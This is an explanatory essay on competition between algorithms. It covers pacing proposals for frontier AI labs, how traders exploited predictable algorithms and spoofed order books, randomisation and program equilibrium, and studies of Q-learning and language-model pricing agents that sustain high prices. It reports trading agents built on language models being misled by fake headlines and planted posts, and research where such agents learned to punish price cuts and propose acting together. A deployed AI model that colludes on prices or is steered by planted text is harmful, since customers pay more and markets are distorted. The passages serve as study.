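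Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 days and 60 to competitive pressure, which fits the payoff table, since a company that waits alone bears the whole loss. Amodei calls the 14 days a first small step and says that the period may grow. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers it hopelessly short. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from dangerous ones. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. Even these totals overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep working with older models during each wait. Still, Anthropic has shown more voluntary restraint than the simple payoff table implies.

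David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many firms that adapt small models for business customers can't. Fixed costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of a revenue of $10 billion, but half of a revenue of $10 million. A batch auction has the opposite effect, because it spares slower trading firms the expense of keeping up with faster ones.

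The objection is much weaker against the waiting period, which would apply only to frontier models. Its strength against audits depends on how small a model the law would cover. Exempting small models also has a drawback, since VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry about models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks argued in September that the companies should slow down without asking for anything in return, and that product liability should discipline them instead of an approval regime. If each developer had to compensate its rival for the harm its advance caused, the second table would turn back into the first, with 5 each if both hold back, 7 for a developer that advances alone and 0 for its rival, and 2 each if both advance. That is still a prisoner's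 dilemma, because compensation removes the harm but leaves the prize for being first. With these numbers, a developer would hold back only if it expected to pay more than 4 in total for each advance, which could happen if it had to compensate the public as well as its rival. But no court can collect more than a company owns, so liability deters least where the possible damage is greatest. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei says liability should stay in force alongside regulation.

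It also matters who writes the rule. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed to slow it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself. In trading, the winners have reason to keep the present rules. A leader in AI could favour new ones out of real concern or because limiting everyone's pace helps to preserve its lead, and the proposal would look much the same either way.

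The comparison is weakest on enforcement. An exchange that adopts batch auctions needs no inspectors, because every order passes through its own computer and a trader can't jump the queue by cheating. AI companies don't train their models through a shared system, so Amodei's plan relies on evaluators with access like that of employees. The American government could require American companies to admit these evaluators, but it has no such power over China. So far, the White House has agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

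## How traders exploit predictable rival algorithms, and the turn to secrecy and randomness

A trader can also beat a rival's algorithm without being faster, by working out what it will do next. In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, did this to an algorithm owned by Timber Hill, a unit of the American firm Interactive Brokers. They didn't know each other, but each found the same flaw and made money from it until the Oslo exchange became suspicious.

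### The Timber Hill case

Timber Hill's algorithm acted as a market maker in three Norwegian shares that few people traded. Its flaw, according to Norway's supreme court (Norges Høyesterett, 2012), was that it raised both its bid and its offer when somebody bought shares from it, however few, and lowered both when somebody sold shares to it. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a Norwegian newspaper, according to Information Age.

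Suppose, with invented numbers, that the algorithm bids 99 kroner, offers shares at 100, and moves both prices by half a krone after every trade. A trader could then proceed as follows:

| Trade | Price per share | Algorithm's bid and offer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 1,000 shares | 100 | 99.50 and 100.50 |
| Buy 10 shares, six times | 100.50, rising to 103 | 102.50 and 103.50 |
| Sell 530 shares | 102.50 | 102 and 103 |
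| Sell 530 shares | 102 | 101.50 and 102.50 |

The trader pays 106,105 kroner and receives 108,385, for a profit of 2,280. The six small purchases cost only about 6,100 kroner but raise the price at which the trader can sell all 1,060 shares. If the algorithm moved its prices in proportion to the number of shares traded, the sales would push the price down as far as the purchases had pushed it up, and the trader would lose the gap between bid and offer.

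Larsen and Veiby also used the trick in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. They usually finished within a few minutes, before another trader could disturb the pattern. Prosecutors charged Veiby with 42 cases and Larsen with 30. Their gross gains were 243,000 and 156,442 kroner respectively, an average of more than 5,000 kroner per case. The exchange's surveillance system raised several alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange paused trading in one of the shares. It examined well over 100 cases, according to *Robotsaken*, a set of seminar slides by Kjøde (2010).

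Oslo's district court convicted both men of market manipulation in October 2010. It gave Veiby a suspended sentence of 120 days and Larsen one of 90, and confiscated 270,000 kroner in total. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and on 2 May 2012 the supreme court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades fell within the wording of the ban, because the small purchases gave a misleading signal of demand and produced an artificial price. They disagreed about whether the law was meant to punish such conduct. The majority, who admitted some doubt, noted that the men had traded openly and done little harm to the market, and that Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices in this way. They also hesitated to make it a crime for investors to adapt to a rival's program. A firm might reasonably choose a crude program and accept some losses because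 a better one would cost more.

The dissenting judges replied that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped, whereas the algorithm carried on for months. This seems the more important point for competition between machines, because a person usually learns from being tricked, while a fixed program responds to the trick the same way every time until its owner intervenes. The prosecutor asked afterwards whether people were now free to manipulate a market if the other party was a robot, and concluded that it would depend on the circumstances (Knudsen (2012), in *Robotsaken*).

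Larsen said that he was still beating algorithms. The bank UBS had recently forgotten to set a lower price limit on one of its programs, and then phoned to ask him to reverse the trade. He declined, according to a Financial Times report that AmCham Norway reprinted as *Norwegian Day Traders Cleared of Wrongdoing*.

### Trading ahead of a seller who must sell

Larsen and Veiby had to trigger a response from the algorithm before they could profit from it, but if a large trader must sell, its rivals only need to know about the sale to profit.

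In *Predatory Trading* (2005), Brunnermeier and Pedersen give an example in which two traders hold 8 shares each. The price starts at 116 and falls by 1 for every share sold. One trader is in financial distress and must sell all 8. The other wants to own the shares in the long run, but it sells its own 8 at the same time, so the price falls to 100 instead of 108. The second trader then buys 10 shares, and the price recovers to 110.

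The distressed trader receives 864 for its shares, compared with 896 if it had been the only seller. The other trader gains the missing 32 by selling 8 shares at an average of 108 and buying them back at an average of 104. Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this predatory trading.

Competition among predators reduces the damage, since each wants to buy back before the others do. With two predators and one distressed seller, the price falls 3.3 below its final level in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's formulas. It falls 0.8 below with six predators and three sellers holding the same number of shares in total, and about 0.3 below with 18 predators and nine sellers. If the healthy traders have enough spare money, they start buying at once instead of preying on the seller, because waiting would let their rivals buy first.

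Predators can also create the distress they profit from. A trader that could have survived a small loss may have to sell if others push the price down far enough, and its sales can then bring down the next trader. The official inquiry into the crash of October 1987 similarly found that some aggressive institutions sold because they expected portfolio insurers to sell more.

### Large orders and their traces

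An investor that isn't in trouble can also reveal its plans. Suppose a pension fund thinks a company's shares are too cheap and buys a million of them in small orders over a day. A rival that recognises the pattern after the first few orders can buy too, which raises the price the fund pays for the rest. In *Back-Running*, Yang and Zhu (2020) call this back-running. Unlike front-running, in which a broker abuses its knowledge of a client's order by trading before carrying it out, back-running uses only the traces of orders that have already traded, and most people accept that it is legal in the United States.

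Yang and Zhu cite two studies with data detailed enough to test the idea. In Sweden, some high-frequency traders at first took the other side of a large investor's order, but switched to trading in the same direction if the order went on for a long time. In Canada, high-frequency traders also traded more in the same direction while a large investor's order was under way. Investors' trading costs there fell after a new charge on electronic messages reduced high-frequency activity.

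Back-running may also slow the market's reaction to information, because investors who expect it have reason to conceal what they know. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and Zhu (2016) concluded that back-running makes prices take longer to reflect an asset's value. The later version, which allows for more investors and back-runners, describes the effects on market quality as ambiguous.

### Spoofing and the Sarao case

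A trader can also mislead rival programs by spoofing, which means placing large orders that he intends to cancel, so that others misjudge supply or demand. Suppose a spoofer adds offers to sell 2,000 E-mini futures slightly above the current price. Programs that use the order book to predict prices then predict a fall, and they sell or lower their bids. If the price drops by one point, the spoofer buys, cancels the false offers and sells when the price recovers, earning $50 on each contract.

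Navinder Sarao did this from a bedroom in his parents' house in west London. According to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he used an automated program, along with other techniques, to place thousands of false orders between January 2009 and April 2014. He admitted to gains of at least $12.8 million. British police arrested him in April 2015, and he spent four months in jail. Britain extradited him in November 2016 to face 22 criminal charges with a combined maximum of 380 years in prison. Two days later he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing.

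In a parallel CFTC civil case, Sarao agreed to sanctions of more than $38 million and a permanent trading ban. Hedgeweek reported that he also admitted successfully manipulating the price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the crash. American authorities said his orders had helped start the crash. But he admitted succeeding on at least 11 other days that are not known for crashes, so spoofing alone is a poor explanation for this one.

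In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention. Prosecutors had asked for no further time in prison, citing his Asperger's syndrome, his prompt confession and his "extraordinary cooperation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020). He had shown investigators how to recognise spoofing in an order book, and the government reprogrammed its detection software accordingly. Prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen people, some from high-frequency firms (BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending*).

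Spoofing has continued since the case. In September 2025 the CFTC penalised a Colorado trader for spoofing in the same futures market, and said his false orders outnumbered his genuine ones five to one (Banares (2025), in *CFTC Sanctions Colorado Trader for Futures Spoofing on CME*).

Trading agents built on language models can be misled by text as well as by orders. In Wang and Saxena's tests, three models sold everything after a fake headline. Wang and Saxena also describe experiments by other researchers in which false headlines reduced a trading system's profits, and in which planted social-media posts spread through multi-agent systems. None of the 15 academic designs they reviewed both recorded where a report came from and checked it against other sources before trading. Commercial systems may be better protected, but false news is potentially cheaper than spoofing, because a spoofer's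 orders may trade before he can cancel them, whereas a false report puts none of its author's money at risk.

### Why randomness protects a trader

Better code would have fixed Timber Hill's problem, but it can't fully protect an investor with a large order, because rivals can exploit any fixed trading schedule they learn.

Suppose a fund must sell a block of shares in either the morning or the afternoon. A predator has enough money to prepare for only one. The table shows what the fund loses and the predator gains, in thousands of euros. The afternoon figure is higher because there are fewer buyers then.

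| | Predator prepares for the morning | Predator prepares for the afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| Fund sells in the morning | 40 | 0 |
| Fund sells in the afternoon | 0 | 60 |

If the fund always sells in the morning, the predator learns this and takes 40 each time. If it always sells in the afternoon, it loses 60. Alternating doesn't help for long, because the predator can learn that pattern too.

Now let the fund choose at random, selling in the morning with probability *p*. The predator expects 40*p* if it prepares for the morning and 60(1 − *p*) if it prepares for the afternoon. The fund does best to make these equal:

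40*p* = 60(1 − *p*), so *p* = 0.6

The expected loss is then 24 whatever the predator does. The predator must also randomise, preparing for the morning 60% of the time, or the fund would choose the safer half of the day. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy, and neither side can do better by changing its mix while the other keeps to its own. The fund could publish the 60% figure without losing anything, as long as it hides which choice it has made today.

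Yang and Zhu found the same logic in a more realistic model, in which an investor knows something about a share's value and trades twice. Suppose she buys 2 shares for every cent by which she thinks the share is too cheap. A back-runner who sees an order for 200 shares can infer that the share is a euro too cheap and compete with her in the second round. If the back-runner's information is accurate enough, her best response is to randomly increase or decrease the size of her first order. She gives up some profit in the first round to protect her profit in the second.

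Randomising is likely to matter in practice, because back-runners' information doesn't have to be very accurate to make it worthwhile. With ten back-runners, it is worthwhile even if the error in each one's estimate is about as large as the volume of uninformed trading. When there are many back-runners, better information can even reduce their profits, because investors respond by hiding their trades more. Real investors could vary the size, timing or speed of their orders, and Yang and Zhu cite evidence that large orders cost more when brokers split them into regular pieces. But their model has only two rounds of trading, and they say they could not solve a fully dynamic version.

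Market makers have a similar reason to be unpredictable. If a firm offers shares at 50.10 and a rival knows the offer will stay there, the rival can offer them at 50.09 and take the customer. Baruch and Glosten (2013), in *Fleeting Orders*, show that firms can protect themselves by cancelling their quotes as soon as others see them and choosing new prices at random. This could explain why quotes flicker when there is no news. In one ten-second interval, traders sent 21,000 messages about shares in the insurer Protective Life but made only one trade.

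The market as a whole can be predictable even if no single quote is. In the model, *n* firms each offer 1/(*n* − 1) of the largest possible order at a random price. If each firm has a 50% chance of matching or beating a given price, the total amount on offer at that price or better has a standard deviation of about 17% of the largest order with 11 firms, and 5% with 101. Customers therefore needn't suffer much from the firms' secrecy towards one another.

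Baruch and Glosten argue that flickering quotes, which traders post and quickly cancel, need not be part of a scheme to manipulate the market, though they don't show that most flickering is innocent. A market maker that is only trying to avoid being undercut also cancels many orders, so a regulator can't identify a spoofer from cancelled orders alone. Flickering also existed before machines dominated trading. On one American trading platform in 1999, traders cancelled more than a quarter of quotes within two seconds.

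### What an unpredictable delegate gives up

Secrecy works against an owner that wants a rival to know what its delegate will do. A state may want its neighbour to be sure that its automatic defences will respond to an attack and will never fire first. If the neighbour can't predict the defences at all, it can't be sure of either.

Secret odds weaken deterrence more than randomness does. Suppose a raid gains the attacker 4 and retaliation takes away 16. The attacker expects a loss if it thinks retaliation is more than 25% likely, so a delegate known to retaliate half the time deters it, as does one known to retaliate every time. But if the owner keeps the rule secret, the attacker may put the chance at 10%, expect a gain of 2.4 and go ahead.

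Reassuring a neighbour is harder to combine with randomness. A delegate that fires without cause in 1% of encounters has about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 50, so publishing the 1% would hardly calm the neighbour. Even if a delegate would never fire first, its behaviour can't quickly show this. By the earlier calculation for records without a disaster, it takes about 300 peaceful encounters to rule out a 1% risk with 95% confidence. The neighbour would learn more, and sooner, if it could inspect the program.

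### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) how much such inspection could achieve. When the two fuel stations in the earlier example competed for a single week, both charged the low price and earned 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had charged the high price.

Now suppose each owner submits a program to set the price, and each program can read the other's text first. Both owners submit the same program, which charges the high price if the rival's program is identical to it and the low price otherwise. Both then earn 10. An owner who submits any other program will face the low price and earn at most 6, so neither has a reason to change, and the stations cooperate even without a second week in which to punish a rival.

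Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any outcome the players could reach by choosing independently, at random if necessary, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if all the others worked against it.

Timber Hill's algorithm was just as predictable as these programs, but it responded the same way to every kind of rival. Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with a rival that has committed itself in the same way, so a rival can't exploit the program by knowing how it works.

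Cooperation that depends on two programs having identical text is fragile, since an extra space would end it. Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) instead proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the rival's program would act towards it and does the same. The randomness keeps two such programs from simulating each other for ever. But each owner must still be sure that the program it has inspected is the one that will run. Reading the code also helps less with a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can interpret line by line.

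Secrecy makes most sense when one side's gain is the other's loss and a rival could exploit knowledge of a particular act, such as the hour of a sale. Some trading venues, called dark pools, provide secrecy by hiding orders until they have traded. In a simulation by Aldridge, traders as a group did 17% better in a dark pool than on an exchange with a visible order book. Disclosure makes more sense when both sides gain from restraint, can inspect each other equally well and can make their own restraint depend on the other's. It can still harm outsiders, as the two fuel stations would use it to overcharge drivers.

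Disclosure may help or hurt the same trader, depending on who learns the information. Brunnermeier and Pedersen regard predatory trading as an argument against very strict disclosure rules, because rivals can exploit a fund that reveals its need for money. But their model implies that a forced seller has little to fear if many rivals have money to spare, since they will compete to buy.

An algorithm's owner can often disclose the rule it follows while keeping its specific actions secret. Similarly, a state with nuclear submarines can announce what would make it retaliate while concealing where the submarines are, and a tax authority can publish how often it audits people without naming next year's cases. Delaying disclosure can serve the same purpose. Market makers in London have preferred to report large trades late, which gives them time to reduce their holdings before rivals can trade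 against them.

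## How learning algorithms come to hold prices high without an agreement

Tennenholtz's programs cooperate because their owners wrote them that way. A pricing algorithm that learns by trial and error is told only to earn as much as it can, and it sees its rival's prices but not its rival's code. In simulations, such algorithms have nevertheless often ended up charging far more than the competitive price, and economists disagree about why. Some algorithms have learned to react to a price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable, which economists call enforcement. Others are just bad at finding the most profitable price, and a rival could profit by undercutting them.

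### Q-learning

Most of these simulations use Q-learning, a method that the computer scientist Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989. The program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face, called a state, and a column for every action. For a seller, the state might be the prices both firms charged last week, and the action the price to charge this week. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that will follow from taking that action in that state, with later profits counting for less. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate in its current row. It then sees what it earned and which state came next, and corrects the cell it has just used:

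new Q(*s*, *a*) = (1 − α) × old Q(*s*, *a*) + α × [π + δ × (highest Q in the row for *s*′)]

Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, π the profit just earned and *s*′ the next state. As in the example of the two fuel stations, δ is the weight on next period's profit. The learning rate α determines how far one new experience moves the estimate.

Suppose that α is 0.15, δ is 0.95 and a firm earns 0.32 a week while both prices are high. Earning that for ever is worth 0.32/(1 − 0.95) = 6.4. Suppose the program's estimate for undercutting is also 6.4. It tries a cut and earns 0.36, but the rival lowers its price too, and the best estimate in the new row is only 5.8. The estimate for undercutting becomes

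0.85 × 6.4 + 0.15 × (0.36 + 0.95 × 5.8) = 6.32

It has fallen, even though the cut raised that week's profit. A program can therefore learn that undercutting doesn't pay without any concept of a rival or a threat.

The table is useful only if the program has tried many prices in many states, so the program must sometimes pick a price at random. Designers usually have it do this often at first and then gradually stop.

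### Programs that punish a price cut and then forgive it

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two Q-learning programs set prices for two firms with similar products. Each unit costs 1 to make. If the prices are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the share of potential customers who buy from the first firm is

*w*(*p*₁) / (*w*(*p*₁) + *w*(*p*₂) + 1), where *w*(*p*) = e^(4(2 − *p*))

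A firm that raises its price loses customers gradually, some to its rival and some who decide to buy nothing (the 1 in the formula). The competitive price is about 1.47, and the monopoly price, which gives the two firms the highest joint profit, is about 1.93. With 100 potential customers, the profits are as follows:

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
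| Both charge 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| First charges 1.66, second 1.93 | 41 | 20 |

The firms therefore face the same dilemma as the two fuel stations. The programs could choose from 15 evenly spaced prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. Each program stored only the two prices from the previous period, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 cells. In the main experiment, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs of programs. The chance that a program chose its price at random was 67% after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million. A pair counted as settled once neither program's preferred price in any state had changed for 100,000 periods.

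On average, the settled pairs earned the competitive profit plus 85% of the gap between it and the monopoly profit, or about 32 in the table's units. That share ranged from 70% to 90% with other learning rates and amounts of experimentation, and was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Most of the gain disappeared when the programs had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, as one would expect if the threat of punishment kept prices up.

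To test for punishment directly, Calvano and colleagues forced one program in each settled pair to cut its price for a single period, then let both follow their learned strategies. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other program charged about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the cut. The program that had been forced to cut also kept its price low in that period. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut was unprofitable in over 95% of cases.

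After a small forced price cut, both programs set even lower prices in the next period, which would be unlikely if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point. The punishment was never permanent. Calvano and colleagues explain that if it had been, random experiments would eventually have trapped the programs in an endless price war.

Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin showed in 2024 that Q-learning programs start a price war not only when a rival cuts its price but also when it raises it, which a firm has no reason to punish. The programs seem to have learned to react to any departure from the usual prices. This still deters a rival from undercutting, but it looks less like a plan to stop cheating than punishing only price cuts would.

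The programs also learn slowly. With mid-range settings, a pair took about 850,000 periods to settle, or 97 years if prices changed hourly. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, cut this to about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years, with a newer method that applies each experience to similar prices as well as to the price charged. Learned punishments made cheating unprofitable in 36% of Frick's tests, and in the rest cheating typically gained only hundredths of a percent.

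Firms could avoid the long learning period in the market by training their programs in a simulation first, but the cooperation doesn't transfer well to new partners. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered almost to its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### High prices without threats

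Other researchers, including groups led by John Asker and Arnoud den Boer, trace high prices to the way the programs learn. In a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, Q-learning programs chose how much to produce and kept output low, which raises prices. Calvano and colleagues point out that programs that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted output even more. Such programs can't punish a rival or take future punishment into account, so they had probably failed to find the most profitable action. The economist Ibrahim Abada and colleagues call this "collusion by mistake".

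One such mistake arises because a Q-learning program updates its estimate of an action's value only when it takes that action. Suppose a large order is worth 10 and a small one 9.5. If bad luck lowers the estimate for the large order to 9.4, the program switches to the small one. Once it stops experimenting, it never places the large order again, so the estimate never recovers. An estimate that is too high does get corrected, because the program keeps taking the action until the estimate falls.

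Tran and Yu found this bias in a simulated financial market based on Albert Kyle's 1985 model (*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, 2026). Two traders know what an asset is worth, and a market maker sets the price after seeing only the total of their orders and random orders from other people. The more the two order, the more the price moves against them. Each would order 0.71 units per unit of value if they competed but only 0.53 in a cartel, and the cartel would raise their profits by an eighth. Ordering less here corresponds to a shop charging a high price.

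Q-learning traders closed 86% of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, which looks much like the result for prices. But when Tran and Yu forced one trader to order its most profitable amount for a single period, the other didn't react, and the first gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Traders that ignored the future restricted their orders even more. A single trader with no rival also ordered less than the amount that would have earned it the most. The restraint vanished when Tran and Yu used a learning rule studied by Asker and colleagues, which also calculates what untried orders would have earned. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji had already described this bias in their work on trading algorithms.

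Punishment would have been difficult in this market anyway. A trader who leaves the cartel typically changes total orders by only about a quarter of the standard deviation of the random orders, so a rule that caught cheating would often punish an innocent partner. When the random orders varied much less, the programs did react to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

High prices can also arise when two programs learn in step. Suppose each fuel station's program tracks its average profit at the high price and at the low price, and ignores its rival. If both programs always change price in the same week, each earns 10 at the high price and 6 at the low one. Neither records the 15 it could earn by undercutting the other, so the high price has the better average in both programs. Karsten Hansen and colleagues found that two identical programs can fall into step like this when nothing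 in the market or the programs is random. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed that programs that experiment at random can also fall into step if they learn slowly enough, although the effect can disappear at other learning rates.

Many firms use a simpler method than Q-learning. They estimate from their own past prices and sales how demand responds to price, then charge the price that the estimate implies is most profitable. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) studies what happens when the estimate leaves out rivals' prices.

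Suppose that production costs nothing and a firm's sales are

100 − 10 × own price + 5 × rival's price

The competitive price is 6.67 and the monopoly price is 10. If the firm's price and its rival's have varied independently, the firm correctly finds that it loses 10 sales for each unit by which it raises its price. But if the two firms' prices have always moved together, it finds a loss of only 5, because the rival's increases sent some customers back. The firm then estimates its sales as 100 − 5 × own price and charges 10, the monopoly price. Its rival does the same, and each earns 500 instead of the 444 it would earn at the competitive price.

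Baek and colleagues proved that prices can start to move together even if the firms first experiment independently. Prices end up above the competitive level if the firms start with similar prices that are all above or all below it. If their starting prices have the same average and it is below the competitive level, prices can reach the monopoly level. Simulations of a rental market with realistic demand also produced high prices, although the firms' programs contained no threats.

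*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) reached a less worrying conclusion than Baek and colleagues did about nearly the same kind of firm. In its model, firms keep experimenting while they set prices. Prices converge to the competitive level if the experiments continue at full strength, but may settle at various levels, including high ones, if the experiments fade. Firms have a reason to keep experimenting, because the one whose price varies most learns most about its demand and loses least. The firms that Baek and colleagues studied experiment only at the start, which probably explains much of the difference.

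### Why it matters whether anyone punishes

Customers pay the same high price whether the cause is a threat or a mistake, but the two cases differ when a firm undercuts its rival's high price. In the example with linear demand, a firm that understands the market would respond to a rival's price of 10 by charging 7.50. It would earn 562.50 instead of 500, while its rival's earnings would fall to 375. If the rival doesn't respond, the firm can collect the extra 62.50 in every period.

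Wu and Zeevi show that this weakness undermines the high prices. In markets with both types of seller, those that take rivals' prices into account earn more than those that don't. Every seller therefore does better by taking them into account, and once all of them do, prices are competitive. A rival had much less to gain from exploiting Calvano and colleagues' programs. Once a program had settled on a strategy, even the best possible response to it would have raised the rival's profit by only about 0.2% on average.

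Unenforced high prices could still last a long time if no owner looks for a better strategy, for instance because they all bought similar software and are content with their profits. But a single competent newcomer could end them, as could a regulator who got firms to experiment more or estimate demand properly. If the high prices were enforced, the newcomer would face a price war, and better estimates would only confirm that cutting prices is unprofitable.

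### Language models as sellers

A firm can also use a language model to set its prices without training it for the task. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested this with GPT-4 in a version of Calvano and colleagues' pricing game. In each period the model received market data from up to 100 past periods and two text files, one for plans and one for insights, which it could rewrite for later periods. Two such agents kept prices above the competitive level.

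Fish and colleagues had three kinds of evidence for punishment. The agents wrote about price wars, implanting different plans changed their behaviour, and they tended to charge less after their rival had charged less. When the rival's previous price was a dollar lower, an agent's price was about 10 cents lower with one version of the prompt and about 2 cents lower with the other.

Tran and Yu object that firms' prices also move together when nobody is punishing anyone. In this game, a firm that cares only about its current profit cuts its own price by 29 to 44 cents for every dollar a rival cuts. When Tran and Yu told a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, to ignore future profits, its figure was 21 cents, twice the higher of GPT-4's two figures. They didn't test GPT-4 itself, so it remains unclear whether its agents were punishing each other.

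Tran and Yu's own test compares two copies of the same market, including the agents' notes and the random numbers that determine which words a model will produce. Suppose both firms charge 1.81. In one copy, Tran and Yu force one firm to charge 1.63 for one period, a 10% cut, and in the other they change nothing. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the first copy and 1.81 in the second, it has matched the cut in full, a response of 1 per unit. Tran and Yu call the response punishment if it is significantly larger than that of a firm interested only in current profit and the cut is also unprofitable.

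The test detected punishment in both cases where it was expected. Q-learning programs in the pricing game responded to a price cut with a cut 1.3 times as large, which confirms Calvano and colleagues' result, and a language model instructed to punish responded with a cut 1.72 times as large. Two identical copies of a model running on OpenAI's servers gave the same answer in only 23% to 45% of calls, which makes the estimates for these models noisier but shouldn't bias them.

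Of nine language models that set prices without training or instructions to punish price cuts, only GPT-5.2 did so. It matched a rival's 10% cut in full, and its written plans often included a rule to do this. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. Most of the other models seemed to follow rules of thumb about numbers. Expressing all amounts in a currency worth a tenth as much should not change the relative price level, but it did in six of seven cases. These models also mentioned price wars in up to 16% of their responses, but none of them started one.

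In the simulated financial market, language models without such instructions earned no more than competitive traders, so they had no collusive profits to protect. Tran and Yu found a significant reaction in two of 140 tests, fewer than the roughly three expected by chance. When traders could send each other messages, one model proposed acting together in about 80% of its messages, but it never made a threat or responded to cheating.

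### What the training rival teaches

Tran and Yu also trained small language models with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat answers that earned more than its other attempts. They varied the rival that the model faced in training, and afterwards paired the model with a copy of itself. The results below are for the first run of each kind with Qwen3-0.6B, a model small enough for a laptop:

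| Rival in training | Price against a copy | Profit, competitive level = 1 | Copy's response to a 10% cut | Does the cut pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | None | No, the price is already low |
| A program that copies the model's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | None | Yes |
| A program that often cheats | 2.00 | 1.49 | Matches it in full | No |

Before training, the model charged far more than the monopoly price and earned only 13% of the competitive profit. After training against a copy of itself, it had learned to add 0.50 to its cost, close to the competitive margin of 0.47, whatever its rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts by ten, it still added about 0.50, although the competitive margin was now 4.73.

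The model learned that undercutting backfires against a rival that copied its last price, so it kept its price high. But this rival never cut its price first, so the model never had to respond to a cut. When the model was paired with a copy of itself, both charged 2.00, and neither would have punished the other for undercutting.

The cheating rival charged the monopoly price but undercut it by 10% to 25% in about half of the periods. All nine models trained against it learned to match its cuts. Seven of the nine pairs of copies then kept prices well above the competitive level. In the other two, the copies undercut each other until prices fell to cost or below. A 10% cut lost money in only four of the seven pairs that kept prices high. With nine pairs in total, the true share in which such a cut loses money could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%.

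Even this enforcement was weak. At a price of 2.00, a firm that cuts to 1.80 for one period earns an extra 8.8 per 100 potential customers. If it then returns to 2.00 and its rival charges 1.80 for the next period, it loses 9.7. The gain and loss nearly cancel, so whether cheating pays depends on what happens afterwards. In some pairs the copies kept taking turns charging the low price, and the cheat made a net gain. Cuts of 5% or less paid even when the rival matched them, partly because 2.00 is above the monopoly price.

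If the model answered a cheat with a price well below the competitive level, the rival stopped cheating for ten periods. Over a 16-period game, this price war would have earned the model 5% more than matching the rival's cuts, but no model discovered it. In each run, the model tried such a price only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat, too rarely for training to reinforce it. When Tran and Yu inserted the price war into one response in ten, the model learned it in all four runs, but in three of them used it only in situations like those where they had inserted it. Q-learning programs, which try every price, found the price war in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed 30 times as much experience.

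### Whether machines "learn to cooperate"

These experiments count against the general claim that machines learn to cooperate. Calvano and colleagues' programs learned to reward restraint and punish cheating, but only after long training with one particular partner. Most of the language models either had a habit, learned or already present, that happened to produce high prices, or had learned only not to provoke a rival.

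Until a rival cuts its price, prices and profits don't show whether an agent would punish the cut or just keep its own price high. Tran and Yu paired a model trained against the cheater with one trained against the copying program, and both charged 2.00. When the second model cut its price by 10%, the first matched the cut and the second lost money. When the first cut its price, the second didn't respond, and the first gained 40% of a period's competitive profit.

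Punishment for price cuts can also weaken with more training. Tran and Yu took a model that punished cuts and trained it further against a copy of itself, which never undercut it. Prices stayed the same, but a 10% cut became profitable.

The results are weaker evidence about the most capable models. Tran and Yu trained models with at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have. GPT-5.2 was the only strong model they tested in the pricing game, and also the only untrained model that punished price cuts. By the end of 2026, several stronger models were on the market. The test also examines only price cuts that last one period, so it could miss an agent that tolerates a single cut but punishes a lasting one.

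Calvano and colleagues suggest that a competition authority could demand a firm's pricing program and test it in a replica of its market, which was never possible with human managers. A rival firm cannot do this and usually has to cut its own price to find out whether the other program will cut its price in retaliation.

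## Evidence of algorithmic collusion in fuel, rental and financial markets

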